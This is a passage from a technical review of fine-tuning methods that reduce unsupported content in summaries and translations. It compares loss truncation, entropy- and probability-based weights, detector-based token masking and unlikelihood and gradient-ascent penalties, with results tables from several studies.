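Cha and Lee turn each example's average entropy Hᵢ into a weight for the whole example:

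wᵢ = N exp(−Hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ)

N is the number of training examples, so the weights average 1. In the other version, the mean log probability replaces −Hᵢ. The weight is then proportional to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a reply with a mean of 0.2 counts twice as much as one with a mean of 0.1. Every example has a weight above zero. All the tokens in an example get the same weight, so "71" and "Durham" would count equally.

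They tested both versions by fine-tuning T5-small (about 60 million parameters) five times on each of three datasets. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the replies draw on encyclopedia passages. FaithDial is a version of that dataset in which annotators rewrote unsupported replies. MediQA pairs web pages with summaries that answer health questions. The scores below, where higher is better, are from Q², which generates questions from an output and checks whether the source gives the same answers.

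| Dataset | Training examples | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Entropy weight | Probability weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 41,489 | 0.695 | 0.746 | 0.804 | 0.795 |
| FaithDial | 33,887 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| MediQA | 578 | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.837 | 0.858 |

Both weights clearly helped on the dialogue datasets. On MediQA, the entropy weight's gain of 0.004 was smaller than the variation between runs, and a second faithfulness score, SummaC, fell from 0.515 to 0.497. The probability weight did better on that dataset, but the result is tentative because there were only 578 training examples and 45 test examples.

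The gain on FaithDial is surprising because its references already stick to their sources, so the weights must have done more than steer the model away from bad references. They may have favoured replies that stay close to the passage, since copied words are easy to predict. ROUGE rose slightly on both dialogue datasets, so the replies did not obviously lose relevant content, but Cha and Lee did not measure length or copying.

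### Do unsupported references have a higher loss?

In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the assumption behind these methods on five datasets: XSum, CNN/DailyMail, plain-language summaries of Cochrane medical reviews, and two collections of simplified sentences, MedEasi (medical) and ASSET (general). They counted a reference as noisy if it contained an entity, such as a name, number or date, that was missing from the source.

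After one pass of fine-tuning, noisy references had a higher average loss than clean ones on all five datasets, but the gap was small. It was widest on Cochrane (0.651 against 0.437) and narrowest on XSum (0.049 against 0.043). The two distributions overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them reliably. Most tokens in a reference are not part of an entity, so ordinary words largely determine its loss.

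The loss on entity tokens alone was a better guide, so Flores and Cohan tried a second version of truncation that adds up this loss and skips the whole example if the total is too high. The table compares the losses on entities in noisy references after one pass and gives the share of model outputs that contained an entity missing from the source.

| Dataset | Loss on unsupported entities | Loss on supported entities | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Entity-based truncation |
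|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 3.39 | 0.30 | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| MedEasi | 2.07 | 0.44 | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Cochrane | 1.59 | 0.33 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 1.84 | 1.45 | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum | 0.95 | 1.35 | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Entity-based truncation worked well on the three datasets where unsupported entities had a much higher loss than supported ones, and had little effect on the other two. On XSum, unsupported entities had a lower loss than supported ones, likely because Flores and Cohan started from a BART model already fine-tuned on XSum. Goyal and colleagues had found that models learn unsupported details late in training, so this model had probably learned many of them before the experiment began.

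Loss can also mislead when an unsupported detail is common. Suppose none of the articles give an age, but 60% of the references say "a man aged" and a number, while the other 40% say "a man from" and a place. After a warm-up, the model gives "aged" a probability of 0.6 and "from" a probability of 0.4, so their losses are 0.51 and 0.92. A cut-off of 0.7 would keep "aged" and drop "from", which removes the only examples of how to leave the age out. The number after "aged" is hard to predict, so the method would probably drop that too. The resulting model would always write "aged" and follow it with an unsupported number.

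The percentages in the table are probably too high, because the software counts any entity it cannot match to the source as an error. It flagged 68.1% of summaries for CNN/DailyMail, far more than the 14% in which Goyal and Durrett reported errors. The comparison between methods is more useful, although the two versions of truncation used different cut-offs on ASSET, CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

On Cochrane, entity-based truncation brought a large improvement but also cut ROUGE from 44.7 to 21.8 and QuestEval, a separate measure of faithfulness, from 0.546 to 0.446. The scoring rule may be partly responsible. It adds up the losses on entities, so a reference with many names and numbers can exceed the cut-off even if the source supports them all. The model then learns mainly from references with few entities. It may write fewer names and dates as a result, which would give it fewer chances to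 get one wrong.

On CNN/DailyMail, Flores and Cohan achieved their lowest rate, 32.0%, by deleting every reference sentence that contained an entity missing from the article and then fine-tuning as usual. This filtering does not use the model's loss.

### Rare but supported words

Suppose the reference had begun "Firefighters have rescued Martin Hale". Most introductions of this kind use "a man", so the model might give "Martin" a probability of 0.02, the same as it gave "71". The two tokens would then have the same loss, although the article supports the name and not the age. The model's probability for a word depends partly on the article, but also on how common the word is, how often references name people and how many other wordings would fit. Dropping every token with a loss this high would therefore remove supported names along with invented ages, which adds to the risk of vague summaries.

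Several recent methods for general fine-tuning deal with the same ambiguity, and Li and colleagues compare some of them in their 2026 paper on token reweighting. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, treating the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The upward push on a reference token is then p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. For "71", the push falls from 0.98 to about 0.02, while for a token with a probability of 0.6 it falls from 0.40 to 0.24. ProFit masks low-probability tokens. EAFT also uses entropy, and reduces the weight where the model confidently predicts a different token.

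The effect of this weighting depends on the task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, and its average score was 21.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, 22.7% with EAFT, 34.4% with ProFit and 37.5% with DFT. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write code, ordinary fine-tuning scored 45.7% and all three methods did worse, with DFT lowest at 40.0%. Improbable tokens in the code examples may have contained more of what the model needed to learn.

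Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, argue that neither probability nor entropy is enough alone. Their method, RankTuner, asks whether a token is less probable than the model's general uncertainty at that position would explain. It multiplies the token's existing weight by:

S = [p · s(H)]^(−K)

Here s(H) is an entropy-based estimate of how many guesses it would take to find the next token by trying the most probable ones first. The exponent K is smaller when the reference token is far down the model's ranking or the model is very uncertain, which brings S close to 1.

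RankTuner and Error Norm Truncation treat the two versions of the "71" example in opposite ways. If the model has spread its probability evenly over 50 ages, S is just over 1. If it has given 0.95 to "man", S is about 4.7, so RankTuner increases the weight of a token that Error Norm Truncation would drop. For mathematics, Yu and colleagues start from a weight of p, as in DFT, so the final weight is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. For general fine-tuning they start from 1, so the token in the second case counts almost five times as much as in ordinary training.

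To test how the method handles noise, Yu and colleagues inserted irrelevant tokens into training text and measured how many were among the 10% of tokens with the highest weights. The share was 55% with entropy-based weights, 40% with probability-based weights and 26% with RankTuner. Weights unrelated to the noise would give a share of about 10%, so even RankTuner favoured the inserted tokens.

The experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues cover mathematics, code and general reasoning, but not faithfulness to a source. For faithfulness, neither way of treating a token can be right every time when the model confidently predicts something different from the reference. If the model predicts with high confidence that the rescue happened on Saturday, but both the article and the reference give Sunday, it should learn from the reference. But it should not learn from a reference that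 has an age the article never gives, where the model confidently predicted the word "man".

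## Weights taken from a comparison with the source

Comparing the reference summary with the source article can distinguish an invented age from a correct but surprising "Sunday", because the article gives the day but not the age. The summariser's own predictions do not reveal this difference, so some methods add a detector, a second model that reads the source and the reference and labels the words that the source does not support.

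For the reference about Mr Hale, a good detector would flag "71-year-old". A program then maps the flagged passage onto the summariser's tokens, since the detector and the summariser may split text differently. A common rule flags every token that overlaps the passage, which here gives "71", "-year" and "-old". The program then assigns each token a weight, in the simplest case 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for the rest. The developer can do this once, before training, so the weights stay fixed, unlike those in loss truncation.

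If the detector is a language model that quotes the faulty passages, its quotations may not match the text exactly. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) have a model correct each quotation until it matches a passage in the text. This worked for 98.1% of quotations on average.

### Checking one grammatical link at a time

The detector in Goyal and Durrett's masking experiment checks dependency arcs, the grammatical links between pairs of words. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) defines a link as supported if the source implies the relationship it expresses. In "rescued a 71-year-old man", one link joins "rescued" to "man" and another joins "man" to "71-year-old". The article about Mr Hale supports only the first.

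The detector is built on ELECTRA, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters. It takes the source and the summary together as input and uses its internal representations of the two linked words to estimate the probability that the source supports the link.

It needs many labelled links for training, and these are hard for people to produce. In their 2020 study, Goyal and Durrett generated them automatically from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. A paraphrasing model wrote ten versions of each input sentence, ranked by probability. Goyal and Durrett assumed that the lowest-ranked versions contained errors, and labelled a link in them as unsupported if it did not appear in the input, the correct paraphrase or the top-ranked version. When they labelled 100 sentence pairs by hand, 82% of the automatic labels matched theirs.

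These labels were a poor guide to XSum. Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained detectors on two kinds of artificial error, low-ranked paraphrases and simple edits such as swapping "iPad" for "iPhone". The detectors were right at least 94% of the time on new examples of the same artificial errors. On human-annotated XSum summaries, they scored between 51% and 54%, where guessing would score 50%.

Goyal and Durrett then trained the link detector on 2,000 of the article–summary pairs annotated for Maynez and colleagues, and its accuracy rose to 78.7%. A detector that judged whole summaries reached only 65.6% when trained on the same examples. But the link detector scored 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, so a developer working with a different kind of text would probably need new annotations.

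### Masking the XSum references

Goyal and Durrett ran this detector over 50,000 XSum training examples and gave every word it flagged a weight of zero. They fine-tuned BART with these weights and compared it with two other versions, one trained normally and one with loss truncation. The detector then checked all three models' summaries of about 11,000 test articles. For 50 of the articles, seven annotators also marked each summary as factual or not.

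| Training | Words flagged by the detector | Summaries flagged by the detector | Human judgements of "factual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1% |
| Detector-based masking | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5% |

The first two columns come from the same detector that set the weights. Masking trains a model to avoid what this detector flags, including its mistakes, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding flags without hallucinating less. Masking also does better in the human judgements, which are independent of the detector, by nine percentage points. With only 50 articles, the size of that gain is uncertain.

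The masked model was still far from reliable, since more than half of the judgements of its summaries were negative. Goyal and Durrett reproduce an example from the task in which all three summaries of an article about Dilma Rousseff, the impeached president of Brazil, contain errors. One has her leaving the presidential palace in "the capital, brussels".

The comparison with loss truncation may be unfair. All three versions started from a BART model that had already been fine-tuned on XSum. Flores and Cohan used a similar starting point and found that the model gave unsupported entities a lower loss than supported ones. Loss truncation would then have trouble identifying the bad references, while a detector that uses the article would not.

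Goyal and Durrett did not report ROUGE, length or any other measure of informativeness, so part of the masked model's gain could have come from leaving information out.

### What the detector's mistakes cost

In the version of the detector used for masking, 62.0% of the words flagged in annotated XSum summaries were unsupported (its precision), and it flagged 83.9% of all the unsupported words (its recall). Goyal and Durrett chose this version because it did best on those same summaries, so both figures are probably a little too high.

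If 300 of every 1,000 words in the references are unsupported, the detector finds about 252 of them, and the other 48 remain as training targets. At a precision of 62.0%, it flags about 406 words in total, so it also masks about 154 supported words, or 22% of the 700.

The rate of 300 is an assumption, and the share of supported words that the detector masks depends heavily on it. If precision and recall stayed the same, that share would be 13% at a rate of 200 and 34% at a rate of 400.

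Even with these mistakes, masking reduces the share of unsupported words among the targets from 30% to 8% in the example. The summariser improved much less, with flagged words falling from 32.2% to 23.7% of its output. One likely reason is that the starting model had already learned to add details, and masking does not directly penalise this. Another is that the detector also flags some supported words, so its count would not reach zero even for perfect summaries.

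The words masked by mistake tend to be those linked to an unsupported word. To turn the human annotations into training labels, Goyal and Durrett marked a link as unsupported if either of its words was highlighted. They then flagged every word in an unsupported link, so even a detector that classified every link correctly would flag "man" along with "71-year-old". This probably explains much of the drop in precision for an earlier version of the detector, from 69.7% on links to 57.5% on words.

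The rule may mask names especially often. In "Bristol flanker Jack Lam", the article supports "Lam" but not "flanker" or "Jack". Both words are linked to "Lam", so the mask would cover the surname too. News writing often attaches titles, ages and first names to surnames, so a model trained this way could be trained on fewer names than the overall 22% suggests.

### Labels from artificial errors, used in translation

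Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, trained a detector without human labels. They took a correct translation or summary, removed some of its words and replaced others at random. BART then filled in the gaps without seeing the source, so it had to invent content. A program compared the result with the original text and labelled every changed word as hallucinated. If BART turned "after his canoe overturned" into "after his kayak overturned", the program would label "kayak" as hallucinated.

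This has two weaknesses. BART may fill a gap with a synonym, which the program then wrongly labels as a hallucination. The method also assumes the original text is faithful, which is usually false on XSum. The more recent *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) relies on the same assumption. Its method corrupts a reference summary, for instance by changing "November" to "October", and trains the summariser itself to tell correct tokens from corrupted ones. If the original reference contained an invented age, the summariser would learn to classify the age as correct.

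Zhou and colleagues scored their detector with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On summaries from four XSum models, it scored between 55 and 66 out of 100. A detector that flagged every word would score between 55 and 69, because between 38% and 53% of the words in these summaries were hallucinated. The trained detector is more selective than that, and its labels carry information, but it would mask a large amount of supported text.

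The detector worked much better on translation. In one model's translations, 18% of the words were hallucinated. The detector scored 66 on them, while flagging every word would have scored 31. Zhou and colleagues also used translation to test training with the labels.

Zhou and colleagues wanted to translate Chinese patents into English but had only 870 translated patent sentences, along with millions of sentence pairs from law, news and subtitles. They trained a first model on all of this and used it to translate 2.9 million more patent sentences. A second model learned from those machine translations as well. This procedure, called self-training, can pass the first model's hallucinations on to the second, so they gave the tokens flagged by their detector a weight of zero in the training loss.

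| Training | BLEU | Words flagged as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 16.14 | 13.69% |
| Self-training | 19.31 | 10.00% |
| Self-training, dropping high-loss sentences | 19.91 | 8.26% |
| Self-training, masking flagged tokens | 20.32 | 6.37% |

The last column again comes from their own detector, but BLEU, which does not depend on the detector, also rose. Because BLEU rewards overlap with a full reference translation, the gain suggests that masking did not make the translations less complete. Adding random noise to the input sentences raised the BLEU score with masking to 21.02.

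Masked tokens still serve as context for later tokens. In another version, Zhou and colleagues tested whether this matters by blanking out the model's internal states at flagged positions, which limits their influence on later tokens. The results were almost the same, with a BLEU of 20.57 and 6.38% of words flagged. Deleting the flagged words from the text before training did worse, probably because it left many ungrammatical sentences.

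Masking helped most with very noisy data. Zhou and colleagues trained Sinhala–English models on text collected from the web, much of it badly matched. With 10 million words, ordinary training failed almost completely, scoring 0.14 BLEU, while training with masking scored 5.18. On Nepali–English, performance dropped sharply beyond 2 million words with or without masking. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many of the Nepali–English sentence pairs were not translations of each other, which would leave little good text to learn from.

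### Graded weights and weights above one

Weights can be fractions between 0 and 1. Min and colleagues ask several models to check the same text, repeat each check, and average the answers into a score for every token. They use the scores to train detectors, but a developer could subtract each score from 1 to get a weight. If 90% of the checks flagged "71" and 20% flagged "man", the weights would be 0.1 and 0.8. That would keep most of what the model could learn from "man", although fractional weights can lose their effect in long training.

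*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation* (2023) multiplies the loss on each training example by the example's score on mFACT, a faithfulness metric it introduces for summaries in several languages. Every token in an example therefore gets the same weight, as with Cha and Lee's weights. The method is meant for transferring summarisation skill from one language to another, which tends to increase hallucination. Compared with several alternatives, it produced summaries that were more abstractive and that people preferred. Their faithfulness was only competitive, so the method's advantage was in avoiding hallucination without resorting to copying.

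In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) instead raised the weight of the tokens that models most often get wrong. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions and, as an additional task, to write out the fact behind each answer. In those facts, they gave a weight of 1.1 to names and other entities, and to tokens that receive a lot of the model's attention.

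This makes sense only if the training text is correct. Hu and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia and wanted the model to recall them without a source. If a news reference contained an invented age, the same rule would make the model learn "71" slightly faster, because the method selects tokens by type, not by whether a source supports them.

The gains from the method as a whole were small. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model can pick the true continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.9% for news and from 58.7% to 61.1% for Wikipedia. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of questions where the model preferred the best answer fell from 24.6% to 24.5%.

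The weights seem to have contributed little. Hu and colleagues trained on the facts with and without extra weight on entities, in both cases combined with a separate method for editing the model's internal states. Adding the weight raised the TruthfulQA score from 51.8% to 52.3% in one comparison, but lowered it from 51.8% to 50.2% in another that used a checkpoint from a different point in training. A weight of 1.1 makes a token's gradient only 10% larger, so a big effect would be surprising. Both benchmarks test factuality, so they provide no direct evidence about faithfulness to a source.

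### How accurate detectors are now

Detectors have improved since these experiments, but they still make many mistakes. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines human-annotated texts from six tasks, including summarisation, question answering and translation. The best detector had an average F1 of 0.518 out of 1. It is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries in which people marked the unsupported passages. GPT-5-mini, a general model not trained specifically for the task, came second with 0.498. GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model now available, so newer ones may do better.

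The fine-tuned detector does not transfer well. It scored 0.835 on RAGTruth summaries but only 0.357 on XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues. About 3% of the words in the RAGTruth summaries are unsupported, compared with 47% in the XSum summaries. Huang and Lane found that the detector kept to the low rate it had learned and so flagged too little on other data. A detector trained mostly on hallucinated text flagged too much.

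Even the 0.835 overstates how well the labels would serve as weights, because the benchmark averages a score over texts, and a detector appears to get full marks for flagging nothing in a text with no errors. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, instead scored detectors by counting characters across all the texts in RAGTruth. On summaries, their best detector, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, had an F1 of 47.6 out of 100. On answers, the best was LettuceDetect, a much smaller model, with 64.4.

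We can repeat the earlier calculation with these figures, now using measured rates of unsupported text for RAGTruth. The counts are per 1,000 words for XSum and per 1,000 characters for RAGTruth.

| Text and detector | Unsupported | Correctly masked | Missed | Supported but masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references, link detector (assumed rate) | 300 | 252 | 48 | 154 |
| RAGTruth answers, LettuceDetect | 54 | 34 | 20 | 17 |
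| RAGTruth summaries, fine-tuned Llama | 29 | 11 | 18 | 6 |

Language models wrote the RAGTruth texts, and developers now often fine-tune on model-written text. Masking would remove less than 2% of the supported text in both RAGTruth rows, so detector errors threaten informativeness much less there than on XSum. But masking would also do less good, because the detector misses well over half of the unsupported text in the summaries.

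Detectors can also be much better at one kind of error than another. Yamada and Arase's own method hides each word of the output and tests how well the model can recover it from the source. A word with no counterpart in the source gets a low score. In RAGTruth answers, the method caught 88% of the text in clear-cut additions but only 14% in clear-cut contradictions. In summaries, it caught 50% and 17%. For example, it missed an error in a summary that said an association had "urged" laws it actually opposed, because the surrounding words were so similar.

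This is the better trade-off for cleaning references like those in XSum, where additions such as Mr Hale's age were about ten times as common as misstatements of the article. A developer whose references often misstate their sources would need a different detector.

### Labels that cover more than the error

Some of the apparent inaccuracy comes from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth. An article names ambush attacks as the leading cause of certain police deaths and also discusses Waze, a navigation app, but a model's summary states that Waze is the leading cause. The human label covers the whole 118-character sentence, although replacing the word "Waze" would correct the main error.

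People often disagree about how much text to mark. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) compares annotators who marked the same 154 answers. Where two annotators had both marked something but not exactly the same text, one set of marks lay inside the other in 22.3% of cases. When each annotator was scored against the majority of the others, the average F1 was 0.653. GPT-5-mini scored 0.642 on the same collection in SHAM-Bench. The two scores are based on slightly different ways of counting text, but they suggest that a detector on this material can already come close to human agreement.

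Huang and Lane found a similar pattern in GPT-5-mini's errors. The model flagged at least part of 75% of the passages that people had marked. When it flagged too much, its passage was on average 23 words longer than the human one, and those extra words alone outnumber the words in a typical XSum summary. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the passages that GPT-5-mini missed entirely, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these misses to mistakes in the human labels. That figure is approximate because nobody checked the classifications by hand.

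Labels written by a language model can be too wide as well. *LEMON* (2026) reports that the errors in its model-written labels were overwhelmingly false alarms, usually covering whole clauses. Masking the tokens under such a label would remove an entire supported statement from the training targets.

A wide label can sometimes help training. If the mask covers only "Waze", the model still learns to continue with "is the leading cause" after it. A mask over the full sentence prevents that, but it also removes training on wording that the article supports. For "a man aged 71", the best mask covers "aged" and "71" but leaves "man".

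Detectors differ in how much text they tend to flag around an error. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) notes that the labelled passages used to train a detector are often longer than the actual error. Its training loss therefore includes a term that depends only on the highest-scoring token in each labelled passage, so the detector can learn to single out the wrong word. *CORTEX* (2026) instead smooths the scores of neighbouring tokens, because human labels come in unbroken stretches. The first approach is more likely to flag "71" alone, and the second is more likely to include "aged".

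ENOKI comes closer to the ideal mask by breaking a sentence into a series of facts, each adding one detail to the last. Given "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China" and a source that mentions only China, it accepts "cultivated in China", rejects "cultivated in northern China" and flags "northern". In the Mr Hale example, it could accept that firefighters rescued a man and reject only the added age, whereas the link detector tends to flag "man" as well.

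ENOKI scored well above earlier detectors on two of three collections, but the measure favours its narrow labels because it counts a prediction as correct if it lies anywhere inside the human label. Belikova and Rykov show that flagging a single character in each labelled passage would earn a perfect score but cover only 3.1% of the marked text, so a high score does not guarantee that a mask would cover enough of each error. Rykov and colleagues did not test their labels by training a summariser on them.

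Labelling a whole training set also takes time. On RAGTruth, the version of ENOKI that uses a large language model takes 7.88 seconds per sentence, while the version built on a small model takes 0.09 seconds and scores only slightly lower. At those speeds, checking the 204,045 one-sentence references in XSum one after another would take about 19 days with the large model and five hours with the small one.

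## Training against unsupported tokens instead of ignoring them

Masking an unsupported token stops a model from learning it, but does little if the model already tends to produce it. The gradient on a reference token's logit is w(p − 1), where w is the token's weight in the loss and p is the probability the model assigns to it, so training with a weight of zero or more can only raise the logit or leave it unchanged. Lowering the probability of an unsupported token such as "71" requires a loss term that increases with that probability.

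One option is to give the token a weight of −1, which changes its loss from −log p to log p. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it raises the ordinary loss instead of lowering it. The gradient on the token's logit is then 1 − p, and training lowers the logit in proportion to it.

The other option is the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the unsupported token. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the derivative of p with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p). Their product is p, so the loss pushes the logit down in proportion to p.

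| Probability of the token | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent barely affects a token the model is almost certain to write, but it pushes at nearly full strength on one the model would almost never write. It also has no natural stopping point, since log p falls without limit as the token's probability p approaches zero. Unlikelihood pushes less as the token becomes improbable, and its loss has a minimum of zero.

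For every token in the vocabulary, the unlikelihood gradient equals the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of the penalized token. Unlikelihood is therefore the same as a negative token weight that shrinks in size as training lowers p.

### Which tokens the penalty reaches

*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) reports that hallucinated tokens in the summaries annotated for Maynez and colleagues had an average probability of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for other tokens, though the values varied widely. At 0.2, gradient ascent pushes a token's probability down four times as hard as unlikelihood does.

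Unlikelihood is weakest on details that could take many values. If a model is certain to write an age but spreads its probability evenly over 50 of them, each age has a probability of 0.02, and the unlikelihood gradient on its logit is also only 0.02. Gradient ascent would push "71" down hard, but the model could still write any of the other 49 ages. Both losses work better on a token that commits the sentence to an age, such as "aged" in "a man aged 71".

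Unlikelihood can also penalise the predictable later tokens of a labelled span much more than the first. After "71", the model gives "-year" and "-old" probabilities close to 1. Masking these tokens makes almost no difference, but unlikelihood pushes them down with a strength close to 1, compared with only 0.02 for "71". The penalty therefore mostly trains the model not to finish the phrase "71-year-old". Ordinary training on supported ages would counteract this, and a developer could avoid it by penalising only the first token of each span.

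Labelling mistakes also do more harm with a penalty than with masking. When a detector wrongly flags "canoe", masking only stops the model from learning the word from that example, whereas a penalty teaches the model to avoid it. On XSum, more than a third of the words that Goyal and Durrett's detector flagged were supported.

### Where the probability goes

Lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others, but the increase isn't shared evenly. Suppose a model chooses among "man", "canoeist" and "71" after "Firefighters have rescued a". The table shows one training step against "71", simplified by changing the logits directly with a step size of 1.

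| Token | Before | After gradient ascent | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.902 |
| canoeist | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.079 |
| 71 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.019 |

Gradient ascent raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, by 0.90 for "man" and 0.08 for "canoeist". This widens the gap between the two logits, so "canoeist", which the article supports, loses more probability than "71" does.

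*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It shows that the most probable alternative is guaranteed to gain probability, and that the effect is worse when the penalised token was less probable to begin with. *SPS* (2026) describes the same process in reinforcement learning, where repeated updates concentrate probability on the top token and make outputs less varied. In summarisation, this could replace specific words with common ones, so summaries could lose detail even when every label is correct.

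Penalizing an unsupported token mainly raises the probability of the model's next choice, which may also be wrong. Suppose a summary puts the rescue in the River Tyne when the correct river is the Wear. If the model ranks "Tees" next, ahead of "Wear", penalizing "Tyne" mainly makes "Tees" more likely.

Gradient ascent can ruin a model over many steps. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied it as a way to make a model forget biographies of invented authors. The model's performance on other material quickly dropped to zero, and it began to produce gibberish. The paper attributes this to gradient ascent pushing about equally hard at every step, even on answers the model has already forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead multiply the gradient by a factor that shrinks as the answer becomes less probable than it was at the start. Unlikelihood has a similar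 effect, although they apply their factor to whole answers.

Ordinary training on good text can keep a model coherent while it is trained against hallucinations. Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *EFUF*, applied gradient ascent to clauses of image descriptions that named objects not in the picture, and ordinary training to clauses with correct objects. In human checks of MiniGPT4, an early image-description model, this cut the hallucination rate from 69% to 39%, but the output often consisted of fragmented sentences. Adding ordinary training on complete descriptions restored fluency, and the hallucination rate was then 45%.

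### Penalising whole summaries

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, tested unlikelihood training on summarization and had people judge the summaries' informativeness as well as their factual consistency, which few studies of these losses do. They fine-tuned BART with the ordinary loss on reference summaries and an equally weighted unlikelihood loss on deliberately corrupted ones. For the version that people judged, they made the corrupted summaries by using a pretrained BART to replace a name or other entity in each reference with an invented one.

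The penalty applied to every token of the corrupted summary. If the corruption moved Mr Hale's rescue to Leeds, the loss would lower the probability of "Firefighters" and "canoe" as well as "Leeds", while ordinary training on the reference would raise the probability of the correct words again.

Three judges compared the results with summaries from ordinary fine-tuning, for 100 articles from each dataset. The remaining judgements were ties.

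| Dataset | More factual | Less factual | More informative | Less informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 26.3% | 11.7% | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 17.3% | 3.0% | 18.0% | 11.0% |

Factual consistency improved on both datasets, while informativeness fell slightly on XSum and rose on CNN/DailyMail. The judges agreed only modestly about informativeness, so the differences in the last two columns are uncertain.

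The result also depended on the choice of corrupted summaries. When Cao and Wang instead penalised summaries that the model had generated with low confidence in a name or number, ROUGE-L on XSum fell from 37.1 to 32.0 and QuestEval fell from 33.1 to 32.0. This method again penalised every token in these summaries, including the correct ones.

Cao and Wang preferred contrastive learning, which trains the model's internal representations of correct summaries to be similar to each other and different from those of faulty ones. In the human evaluation, contrastive learning replaced errors with correct content more often than unlikelihood training did. We would expect this, because unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a wrong word without supplying the right one.

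### Penalising only the labelled words

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, restricted the penalty to unsupported words. They had four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters summarise news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and chat conversations from SAMSum. They used these summaries instead of the datasets' own references because people generally prefer summaries written by language models. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o then marked the spans that the source did not support.

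Huang and colleagues obtained 111,897 training summaries this way, of which about 43% contained a marked span. On SAMSum, the share was 83% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, and 30% for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. They did not validate GPT-4o's labels, and they describe the labels' reliability as an open question.

When they train with gradient ascent or unlikelihood, a summary with no marked spans contributes ordinary loss on all its tokens. A summary with marked spans contributes only the penalty on the marked tokens, and its other tokens serve only as context. The penalties are weighted by a setting called ε, and the ordinary loss by 1 − ε.

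They also tested task vector negation, which edits the model's parameters after training. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on hallucinated ones. Subtracting the original parameters from each copy gives two "task vectors", which record how each kind of training changed the model. The final model is:

original + (1 − ε) × faithful vector − ε × hallucinated vector

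Subtracting the second vector is meant to move the model away from hallucination. The subtraction may also remove other things the second copy learned, such as how to write a summary, which is why the faithful vector is needed. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) describes an earlier method for dialogue that subtracts a similar vector with a separate scale for each parameter. The method can also add a vector learned from abstractive replies to discourage copying.

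The baseline was fine-tuned only on summaries with no marked spans. It had therefore already discarded every summary that GPT-4o faulted, so the comparison measures what the bad examples add beyond filtering them out. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SAMSum, where higher is better in every column:

| Training | ε | G-Eval | AlignScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | – | 4.58 | 0.900 | −3.143 |
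| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 4.64 | 0.918 | −3.158 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.5 | 4.75 | 0.918 | −3.198 |
| Task vector negation | 0.3 | 4.76 | 0.928 | −3.213 |

G-Eval is GPT-4o's rating, out of 5, for consistency with the source. GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so the models may partly have learned to avoid text that GPT-4o rates poorly. AlignScore, which also improved, comes from a separate model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

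Unlikelihood was the most dependable method. It raised both G-Eval and AlignScore for all four models on all three datasets, with G-Eval gains from 0.06 to 0.24. Task vector negation lowered G-Eval for Llama 3.2 1B on every dataset, and gradient ascent lowered it for the same model on XSum.

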